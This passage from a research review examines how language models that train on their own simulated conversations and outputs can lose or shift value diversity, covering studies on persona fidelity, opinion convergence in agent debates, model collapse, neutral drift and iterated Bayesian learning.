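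*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) repeats the loop far more often by using reinforcement learning, which updates the weights after every batch of scored attempts. The training material consists of 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the best quality. The model plays one persona and a frozen copy of its current version plays the other. They talk for up to seven turns, and then a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, it scores the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it serves "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they haven't, the score is zero.

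For each dilemma the model produces eight such conversations, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. The size of the push on conversation $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. If seven conversations score 4 and one ends without agreement, the average is 3.5. The failed conversation then gets a push of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4, so the pressure against holding out is seven times as strong as the reward for any one agreement. The rule makes no exception for a dispute in which both sides have good reason to stand firm.

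Over 1,900 training steps, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The score of the worst conversation in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best reached roughly 5 by mid-training, so the judge's scores bunched together near the top. The researchers tracked win rates, agreement and speed but not the variety of solutions, so it is unknown whether the solutions also became more alike. They acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise, and that a model negotiating only with itself may see a limited range of strategies. They also switched off the penalty for drifting from a reference model, a type of penalty that helps DPO preserve variety, because earlier work had found that it restricts exploration.

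## How much disagreement simulated societies contain

A judge can only keep positions that someone in the simulation has voiced. If every simulated neighbour reacts to the loud radio in the same way, the training data is narrow before any weights change. The SANDBOX and MATRIX teams did not measure how far their agents' values differed. Other researchers have measured this in simulated societies, mostly with fixed weights, so that any loss of variety comes from the simulation rather than from training.

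### Personas that never express their values

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, work, family and politics. They gave each persona a respondent's age, job, country, religion and similar details, a randomly chosen communication style, and a low, middle or high position on each of two scales that social scientists use to map cultures. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

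GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B played these personas in private two-person discussions of 15 topics, such as the retirement age, retail unions and limits on farmers' water use. Each persona took part in about six discussions on average. A summary of each discussion and its apparent effect on the persona's values was added to the persona's memory, so changes could build up.

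The study tests separately whether personas fail to express their assigned values from the start and whether they drift away from them later. For the first test, a judge model read each persona's first two conversations and rated it on a five-point version of each scale. Under the strict rule, a persona assigned traditional values had to come across as at least leaning traditional. For the second test, the researchers compared those conversations with the persona's whole history. They also repeated the experiment with 82 personas that had a value profile but no demographic details.

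| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | The same, without demographics | Drifted later | The same, without demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% | 8.5% |

With full personas, more than half failed at the start in every model. Counting a balanced position as a success too raised the success rates only to 52.5%, 47.5% and 37.1%. Fewer than 7% drifted afterwards.

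The drift figures probably understate later change because the whole history includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of it on average. A persona that already talks the way the model usually does also has little room to drift further. The judge is another weak point, since its agreement with two human readers on 40 conversations was only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate and base their argument on the large gap between early failure and later drift.

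That gap matters because the two problems need different remedies. If values fade over a long exchange, a developer can shorten the conversations, remind the model of its persona or throw away the later turns. These steps don't help when a persona built from a devout farmer talks like a secular office worker from its first sentence. The developer then has to change the prompt or the model, or test each persona and drop the ones that fail before recording any data. The demographic experiment also suggests that the two problems are separate. Removing demographic details helped GPT-4o and Gemini a great deal at the start but didn't reduce drift in any model. The slight rise in drift means little, since 3.7% of 82 personas is three. The improvement at the start may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the 82 personas to cover all the combinations of values, and that mix may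 have been easier to play than the main sample.

Personas told to be persuasive also had higher odds of failing, about three times as high with Gemini and Gemma and five times as high with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned communication styles at random, so the instruction probably caused the difference. Atif and colleagues suspect that asking a model to persuade triggers general habits of argument that crowd out the persona's own values. If so, loops whose agents bargain or campaign may be especially likely to lose the variety their designers wrote into the prompts.

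### How rare combinations become common

The failures moved personas away from the middle of both scales, but not all in the same direction. The share in the middle fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The share combining traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to 18.4%, 37.2% and 39.2%, respectively. The topics may explain part of this rise, since unemployment benefits and crop prices tend to lead people to talk about economic security whatever their values are. Several combinations that were rare in the survey sample, such as secular values with survival values, also became more common with all three models.

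Rare combinations of values can become more common even if no persona drifts. Suppose 2% of personas have a rare combination and 20% have a common one. Suppose also that the model misplays 40% of all personas, whatever their values, and that each of these two groups receives a tenth of the misplayed personas from outside it. The rare group loses 0.8 percentage points and gains about 3.9, so it grows to 5.1%. The common group loses 8 points and gains 3.2, so it shrinks to 15.2%. Errors by the judge would have the same effect, so some of the growth in rare combinations may be measurement error.

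Such a society could have higher entropy than the survey population and still represent it badly. A developer who checked only for narrowing would miss this, and the next round of training would include too many simulated people with unusual values and too few moderates.

### The pull of the model's own view

An earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), tracked simulated agents' opinions throughout debates. A model wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The personas then debated these topics with each other and with a "default" agent described only as "You are an American". Before the debate and after each cycle of replies, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The ratings never entered the conversation,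 and the researchers ran each set-up 40 times.

In the main experiments, with GPT-3.5, the default agent's position hardly changed, and the partisan agents moved towards it. On three of the topics the default agent leaned Democratic, and the Republican agent moved far from its starting position. On illegal immigration the default agent took no clear side, and the two partisans met near the middle. The partisans moved in the same directions when the default agent was absent.

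Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate and moved towards the default view. Like-minded people, by contrast, tend to become more extreme. In a 2023 study by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, supporters of the same English party grew more polarized when they discussed policy together.

These results do not necessarily contradict the low drift that Atif and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different stretches of time. In the debates, opinions moved most in the first cycle, when each agent had spoken once, and little after the ninth message. Conversations in the later study averaged nearly ten turns, so a shift this fast would happen within the first two conversations and count as failure at the start. A persona can therefore pass a questionnaire before a simulation and still lose its opinion within a few messages.

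Agents could move because they listen to each other or because the model has a view of its own. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread, covers only the first:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$ (the weights add up to 1), and $\lambda$ is its susceptibility to the group. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted models of this kind to 20 rounds of group discussion and found average susceptibilities above 80%. Qwen2.5 agents held on to their own opinions more than the others. Three agents with opinions of 2, 5 and 8, equal weights and a susceptibility of 0.8 end at 4.4, 5 and 5.6. The spread falls by 80% while the average stays at 5, so opinions narrow without amplification.

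Listening alone would not explain the Republican pairs, though. If both partners are equally influential, listening leaves the pair's average unchanged, and over 40 pairs any differences in influence should roughly cancel. More generally, the Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps every opinion within the group's starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that this holds for some model families but not others. In the others, agents move towards an anchor that differs from their first opinion, and their support for the correct answer leaves the group's starting range. Those experiments used questions with a correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

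People who talk to each other also converge somewhat, so simulated groups should be compared with human ones. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans, with each group discussing one of 107 topics on which people tend to disagree. Participants privately rated their opinion before and after chatting with each of the other three in turn. Language models then played a "digital twin" of each participant, using that person's background, first opinion, reasons and first post. The groups of twins converged more strongly than the human groups. After supervised fine-tuning on the human discussions, three smaller models came closer to the human level, including on topics they had not trained on, but they still differed from people in how individuals updated their beliefs.

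### Changing the model behind the personas

To find the source of the pull, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model through supervised fine-tuning but kept the persona descriptions the same. They wrote 10 open questions about politics, and the model generated 90 similar ones. Mistral 7B, playing a Republican, then answered each question 20 times. The researchers trained the model for one pass on these 2,000 answers, which took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card, and repeated the debates.

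All the agents shifted towards the Republican view, including the Democrat. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many weights the researchers allowed to change. Larger shifts reduced general ability, and the model that gave the 1.9 rating scored 48.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 59.0%. DPO on pairs contrasting Republican answers with Democratic ones lowered the rating to 0.4, while the MMLU score fell only to 57.0%. Training on Democratic answers moved the debates towards the Democratic view.

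Since the persona descriptions stayed the same, the new pull must have come from the weights. The experiment also shows that a small amount of self-generated data can shift every character a model plays. If the same weights generate both the answers and the simulated reactions, a shift in one round could also change the simulated critics' views, leaving less opposition to the next shift. But the researchers chose the direction and trained on one persona's views in a single round, so the result doesn't show that a loop would move this far without steering.

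### Long conversations without a topic

Agents can also lose variety when they have nothing in particular to argue about. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran three conversations for each of five models, in which three copies of the model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. No model learned from the conversations. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. The average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192.

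"Collapse" is a strong word for part of this evidence. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different meanings in a set of texts. Divided by the number of texts, it fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. The effective number of topics per ten rounds fell more, from 2.38 to 1.65. The conversations lost some variety, but more of the effect comes from how narrow they were from the start.

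Kong and colleagues tried thirteen remedies, usually in runs of 200 rounds, and none reliably restored variety of meaning. The remedies included prompts that asked for diverse ideas, larger groups, model versions with fewer safety restrictions, and a change to the model's internal activations that cut its tendency to agree by 58%. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 about 36 times as many different words, but its average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense. Most conditions had three runs per model, so the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

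The researchers took six questions from the forum AskReddit and had four models discuss them at the same length as the human threads. The distance from the start averaged 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and the Vendi scores were 0.562 and 0.249. The Reddit threads had many more participants, and adjusting for this reduced the Vendi gap from 0.313 to 0.225. The comparison also depends on the choice of human text. Atif and colleagues used a different set of human dialogues and found that the people resembled one another more in content than their personas did (an average similarity of 0.73, against less than 0.6).

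These results concern topics and meaning and reveal little about values, because embedding distances capture a text's topic far better than the side it takes. The study's closest measure of values places the texts on scales such as individualism to collectivism. Over 200 rounds, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism, so the direction depended on the model. Kong and colleagues also warn that text from closed conversations may have lost variety before anyone trains on it. A training loop could then narrow the data twice, when it generates the scenes and when it trains on them.

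### Mixing value profiles and mixing models

There is some evidence that giving agents different values makes their views more varied. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all played by Llama 3.1 70B. Some agents received values drawn from stories about ethical dilemmas, and others received none. After 25 rounds of free conversation, each agent proposed two rules for its community. Among agents without assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were what the researchers call Rousseauian, meaning cooperative norms that rest on consensus. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean rules about individual rights and fair procedure.

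Assigned values widened the range, but four in five rules still came from one tradition. Huang and colleagues also conclude that diverse groups keep their values more stable, and that extreme diversity leads to instability. They give few figures for either claim and describe the work as a pilot study.

Xu and colleagues measured the differences between agents more directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, told agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as typical members of different national cultures. For two agents with answers $x_k$ and $y_k$ to question $k$, the diversity score is

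$$\text{Div}(x,y) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on that question. The researchers average this over all pairs and express it on a scale from 0 to 100. Two agents who differ by one step on every four-point question would score 33.

The main test used Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The majority answers of real respondents in these countries scored 44.07 for diversity. The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12 when it played all five agents, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 25.06. Random variation between answers accounts for some of the models' scores. The human score leaves out all disagreement within each country, so a real group of five individuals would probably differ more. Diversity was almost unrelated to accuracy about each culture (a correlation of −0.12 across the models),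 so agents can give roughly the right answers for their countries while differing too little from one another.

Because each agent answered independently, Xu and colleagues could evaluate all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures. The most diverse mixture was 1.65 points more diverse than the best single model, but most of the gap to people remained. Another mixture was 3.18 points more diverse than a comparable single-model system and also more accurate about the cultures. Adding more agents widened the gap to the human reference.

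The mixtures showed this extra variety in a survey where no agent saw another's answers. When agents in single-model systems saw the others' answers before giving their own, diversity fell in every system tested, by 1.27 points on average, and did not return to its original level in later rounds. That loss is nearly as large as the biggest gain from mixing models, measured against the best single model. Xu and colleagues did not test whether mixed systems lose as much. In Kong and colleagues' open-ended conversations, a trio of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 covered no wider a range of content than groups of identical models.

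## Training on unselected copies of the model's own answers

Simulated scenes can lose variety before training begins, and a judge can remove more. To see what copying does on its own, suppose a developer trains the model without a judge. The model writes a batch of answers, trains on all of them, and then writes the next batch. The mix of answers still changes from round to round. Each batch is a finite sample, so rare answers sometimes go missing by chance. The model also copies the batch imperfectly, because its prior (its tendencies before it saw the batch) affects what it learns. These two effects can work in opposite directions.

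### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran such a loop with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations became the training set for the next generation of the model. The researchers repeated this up to the ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

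They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. For chains that then trained only on generated text, the paper reports a degradation of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means perplexity rose by that much. The degradation was minor when every round included a random tenth of the original data. Given a prompt about medieval English church towers, the first model continued with cathedrals, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

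The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, and also more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Model collapse therefore combines narrowing with accumulating errors. Shumailov and colleagues trace it to three sources: a finite sample loses information, a model may be unable to represent the distribution it is learning, and the training procedure has its own biases. A perfect learner would avoid only the last two.

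The experiment doesn't isolate that first source. The researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the rest, so it removed unusual wording before chance could. They also carried forward whichever model did best on real validation text, a mild form of selection that should have slowed the damage.

### Neutral copying

The Wright–Fisher model from population genetics describes how variety is lost through random sampling alone. Each generation is a random sample of the last, and no gene variant has an advantage. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that word frequencies follow exactly this model when a very simple language model, which learns only how common each word is, trains repeatedly on its own output. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets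 earlier findings of lost diversity in language models the same way.

The same arithmetic works for advice. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers to the radio dilemma recommends knocking on the neighbour's door and the rest recommend a letter to the landlord. The model writes $N$ answers, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. Its share $p'$ then has

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p, \qquad \text{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

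A natural measure of variety here is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, which is $V = 2p(1-p)$. Sampling errors in $p$ average out, but errors in either direction make $V$ smaller on average, and the expected loss works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[V'] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V$$

With a 60/40 split, $V$ starts at 0.48. With 100 answers per round, its expected value falls to 0.43 after ten rounds, while the expected share of answers that recommend knocking stays at 60%. Copying alone therefore narrows the range of advice without systematically amplifying the model's leaning.

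That is an average over many runs, and a single run can look quite different. After ten rounds, the share of answers that recommend knocking has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 75% in one run could easily be due to chance, but an experimenter with only that run might report it as amplification. If the loop continues long enough, every run ends with a single answer. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the probability of ending on a given answer equals its original share, so about 60% of runs would end up always recommending the knock and the other 40% the letter.

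Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. The chance that an answer with share $p$ is missing from a sample of $N$ is $(1-p)^N$. For an answer with a 2% share and a sample of 100, this is about 13%. For the letter to the landlord, at 40%, it is almost zero. If the next model copies the sample exactly and no older data remains, a missing answer never returns. Replacing only half of the data in each round cuts the variance to a quarter, and an answer missing from the new sample survives in the half that stays.

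Variety halves in about $0.69N$ rounds, but it isn't obvious what $N$ is for a real model. If the model wrote eight answers to each dilemma and learned each dilemma separately, $N$ would be 8 and $V$ would fall from 0.48 to about 0.13 in ten rounds. If it learned one general habit from thousands of dilemmas, $N$ would be in the thousands and $V$ would barely change in ten rounds. Language models generalize between similar questions, so $N$ is probably somewhere in between.

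Riis also ran the loop on a model that predicted each word from the two before it, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten generations, the rarer two-word contexts disappeared. The model then relied on shorter contexts, which made its text more generic. A word can therefore survive even when the phrasing that made it distinctive is lost.

### Sampling that favours common answers

Under neutral copying, the model writes each answer as often as its probabilities imply. In practice, developers usually change those probabilities when they generate text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that a low temperature, which reduces randomness, makes probable tokens more probable, and that cutoffs on improbable tokens remove rare content. These effects compound when the output becomes the next training set.

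Suppose the choice between knocking and the letter comes down to a single token. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of knocking become 1.66 to 1, so its share rises from 60% to 62%. If each new model copies the output exactly and again generates at 0.8, the share reaches 78% after five rounds and 98% after ten. A common cutoff keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and it would remove the letter altogether once its share fell below 5%. Sampling settings can therefore quickly amplify a leaning even when no judge selects the answers. A developer who wants to isolate the effect of copying has to generate at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

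### The pull towards the prior

Training adds a further bias. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how far trained networks depart from pure Wright–Fisher sampling and concluded that a real learner behaves like Wright–Fisher plus a "signed, measurable bias". The theory of iterated learning predicts the direction of this bias.

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced, as children learn a language from adults who once learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, a probability for each hypothesis $h$ (in their case, each possible language). After hearing data $d$, it updates to

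$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each learner adopts a hypothesis and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need to adopt a given language.

They first considered learners who choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its updated probability. A chain of these learners converges to the prior whatever data it started with. To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. The learner produces data from it, and the next learner draws a hypothesis from $P(h \mid d)$. This is the distribution of the first learner's hypothesis given the data, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. The distribution therefore stays the same from one learner to the next, and if learners can get from any hypothesis to any other, the prior is the only distribution that does. The starting data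 loses its influence because only the first learner sees it, while every learner uses the prior.

Learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis can amplify a weak shared preference until almost all of them adopt the same hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, learners choose between two languages, with a 60% prior for the first. Each learner hears one utterance. Half of the utterances fit both languages equally well, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. If learners choose each language at random in proportion to its probability, the first language's share settles at 60%. If they always choose the more probable language, the formula in the paper gives about 95%, and it gives the same figure for any prior between 50% and 95%.

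It is unsettled which kind of learner a fine-tuned language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish mention that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis. But a language model's weights represent a distribution of answers, and under some conditions training may come closer to reproducing that distribution than to choosing its most probable answer.

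### Which leaning is the initial one

For values, the hypothesis could be a leaning, such as the share of neighbour disputes in which the model recommends knocking on the neighbour's door. Suppose the learner's prior is equivalent to having already seen ten cases, five each way. The developer has trained the model to recommend knocking 90% of the time, and each round has 20 observations. In the first round, 18 of the 20 favour knocking, so the new leaning is $(5 + 18)/(10 + 20)$, or about 77%. Training on answers from this updated model lowers the leaning to about 68% in the next round. Each round removes a third of the remaining distance to the prior's 50%.

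The pull weakens with more data per round. The table tracks the same 90% leaning, with the same prior, for three training set sizes.

| Observations per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| 200 | 88% | 86% | 81% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

This example assumes restarted training, so the same prior applies in every round. Under continued training, the result of the first round becomes the prior for the second. A Bayesian learner that kept adding observations would reach 77% in the first round and, on average, stay there.

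The pull toward the prior can narrow or widen the range of answers, depending on where the prior is centred. With a prior centred on 50% and 20 observations per round, an answer that goes missing in one round can come back in the next, and $V$ settles at about 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5. With a prior centred on 95%, a loop that starts from an even split goes to 65%, 75% and 82% over three rounds, and $V$ falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The second case may be closer to current chatbots, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that chatbots give one-sided advice on dilemmas that divide people evenly.

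"Initial leaning" can therefore mean two things. If it refers to the prior in the original weights, a loop can strengthen it, especially if the starting data is more balanced than the prior. If it refers to a trait that a developer implanted before the first round, restarted training should, in theory, gradually remove it. An experiment that plants a trait and follows it, as Roe and colleagues did, tests whether the trait survives the pull toward the prior, but provides little evidence about whether the model's own tendencies grow.

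### Language models as Bayesian learners

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models. It proves that, after enough generations, a chain of learners becomes certain of one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain. The proof treats each generation as one pass of expectation-maximization, a statistical algorithm that alternates between two steps, which here are producing data and learning from it. Each pass raises the prior probability of the current hypothesis or leaves it unchanged, so the chain moves towards a peak.

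The proof needs several assumptions:

- All generations share the same prior.
- Each learner updates by Bayes' rule and then adopts the most probable hypothesis.
- Each generation produces enough data to represent its hypothesis well.
- The filter either admits a hypothesis or excludes it, with nothing in between.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods break some of these assumptions. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the most probable hypothesis, because the learners who choose at random in Griffiths and Kalish's analysis would reproduce the prior instead of becoming certain of its peak. The assumption about data also has a drawback. Ren and colleagues note that a very large sample slows the chain, because each learner then recovers almost exactly the previous learner's hypothesis. With unlimited data and clearly distinct hypotheses, the chain would not move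 at all. So the theory predicts where a chain is heading better than how far it will get in a few rounds.

Their first two experiments passed examples between models through the prompt, without changing any weights. In one, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to work out which of five objects turned on a light. Each object could be marked on, off or undetermined, which allows 243 rules. The model inferred a rule, used it to generate new examples, and passed only those examples to the next generation. The entropy of the model's distribution over rules fell almost to zero in a few generations, and faster at lower temperatures.

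The researchers then deliberately changed the prior by renaming one of the objects "screen" and adding an instruction to turn the screen off after the experiment. The instruction did not affect what lit the light, but it made rules with the screen marked "off" more probable. Over the generations the models moved towards those rules, and did so faster when the starting examples gave weaker evidence against those rules. With weak evidence, the probability of "off" rose to nearly 1 for five of the six strengths of bias tested.

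In the second experiment, a model invented acronyms, 20 per generation. The starting batch contained between 2 and 10 acronyms that were common words. When the model learned from its previous batch, at least 92% of the final acronyms were common words for every starting number except 2, where the share was 44%. This fits the theory, because language models tend to prefer common words. When the model was shown only uncommon acronyms from the accumulated pool, the share was between 22% and 50%.

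The third experiment did change weights, by repeatedly applying DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the model's answers grew longer with each round. But another model had ranked the answers for helpfulness and may have preferred longer ones, so the result can't show what copying would do by itself. Ren and colleagues' evidence on training without a judge is therefore limited to rules and word choices that models passed on through prompts.

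### Ten rounds from the same starting weights

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten rounds. In each round, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short text prompts, and they fine-tuned the original base model on the new batch (restarted training). They compared three filters, which kept all the passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated highest, and ran every condition five times. The larger model checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

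One of their measures was compositionality, or how closely similarity in sentence structure follows similarity in meaning. In LLaMA-2 without a filter, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With the random filter it ended at 0.33, and with the quality filter at 0.48. The researchers suspected that the early rise might only reflect the removal of noise from human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular. Compositionality again rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33. The two chains started from different values and ended at almost the same one, as expected if the same prior acts in every round.

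Guo and colleagues grouped 50 sentence types by frequency and found that after ten rounds the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Verbs also became more regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round.

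Chance can explain little of the loss of variety. With 50,000 passages per round, neutral copying keeps 99.98% of the variety over ten rounds, and only a construction that appeared a handful of times could disappear by chance. Consistent with this, randomly cutting the sample to 35,000 passages had no detectable effect. The remaining possible causes are the model's own tendencies and the sampling settings. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least probable tokens, both of which favour common constructions. The early peak in compositionality came in round four at a temperature of 1.0 and in round two at 0.5. Reducing the sample to 5,000 passages also moved the peak earlier, to the first or second round.

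Some of the evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. Guo and colleagues treat a fall in the Zipf exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign of narrowing. The exponent describes how quickly word frequencies drop from the most common word to the rarest, so with a fixed vocabulary, a lower exponent would mean that the model uses words more evenly. The researchers also describe the link to Bayesian learners as a structural analogy, and leave open when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian updating. Compositionality rose and then fell, which is another reason for caution because Ren and colleagues' result predicts steady movement towards a peak.

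*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of deep linear networks trained on generated data can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset instead of degrading. It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, which rely on nonlinear steps that these networks lack.

### Why reports of self-training disagree

Some studies find that models improve when trained on their own output, while others find that they get worse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, suspected that the studies differed mainly in their design. Reports of improvement usually involve capable models, carefully written prompts and filters, and scores on practical tasks, whereas reports of collapse usually involve small models and unguided text generation, measured by perplexity.

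They therefore combined capable models with unguided generation. Their OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, generated a billion tokens per round by continuing prompts of 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the pretraining data. Each model then continued its pretraining on the new text, for three rounds. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, did not use continued training. The average score on six benchmarks fell in all six settings, by between 0.9 and 2.2 points. The researchers call this "collapse", which seems a strong word for such a small loss, although more rounds might have enlarged it. In a control run with a billion tokens of real text, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, so the training procedure itself did not cause the decline.

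Nakamura and colleagues also tried keeping only text with low, medium or high perplexity, as measured by the model itself, but none of these filters produced a gain. They conclude that successful self-training probably depends on what people add through prompts, task choice and checks. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a filter helped when a larger model judged whether the text communicated anything. Both results suggest that the useful information came from outside the self-training loop.

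The drop in diversity did not track the drop in quality. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings of the generated texts. For the smaller model, it fell most with 64-token prompts, from 0.242 to 0.195 after three rounds, yet the benchmark average fell least in that setting. A developer who watched only the benchmarks could therefore miss a loss of diversity. With no prompt, the larger model's diversity rose slightly in the first round before falling.

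None of these experiments measured values. Shumailov and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted Wikipedia text, Guo and colleagues tracked grammar and word use, and Nakamura and colleagues tracked task scores and the similarity of texts. Their results show that rare wording can disappear when models train on their own output. Rare opinions probably can too, although variety of wording is a poor indicator of variety of values.

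### Political lean over twenty generations

The closest evidence on values comes from Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They tracked the political lean of generated tweets over 20 generations. In each generation, they picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on posts from a growing pool. The model then added its own posts to the pool. New human posts could also be added, which other researchers have proposed as a remedy for collapse. The human data were tweets by US senators, in five mixtures from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. A larger model rated the lean of each generated tweet.

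The outcome depended on the starting mixture. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing data both led to more moderate tweets. Moderately left-wing data led to tweets further to the left, and moderately right-wing data led to tweets that leaned left. Kovač and colleagues describe three regimes, in which training reduces, amplifies or reverses the bias. A single pull towards a mildly left-wing prior would produce all three. Tweets to the left of that prior would move right, tweets between the centre and the prior would move further left, and moderately right-wing tweets would cross the centre.

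This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the models were imitating senators instead of stating their own views. The effect also varied with the type of text. In separate experiments, training on human data from one website rarely affected the quality or variety of generated posts imitating another. If values behave similarly, a model's advice on neighbour disputes could narrow while its advice on money stays varied.

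The researchers also counted how many tweets fell at each point on the political scale. Over the generations, strongly partisan tweets on both sides became less common, neutral tweets became more common, and the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. For the strongly partisan mixtures, the loop therefore reduced positions at the ends of the scale and also weakened the initial leaning.

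## How repeated selection moves and narrows values

Training a model on its own answers without selecting among them roughly preserves its average leaning, apart from the effects of chance, the sampling settings and the prior. A judge adds a consistent push by giving some answers more weight in the training data than others in every round. The same arithmetic applies whatever the judge prefers.

### From picking answers to reweighting them

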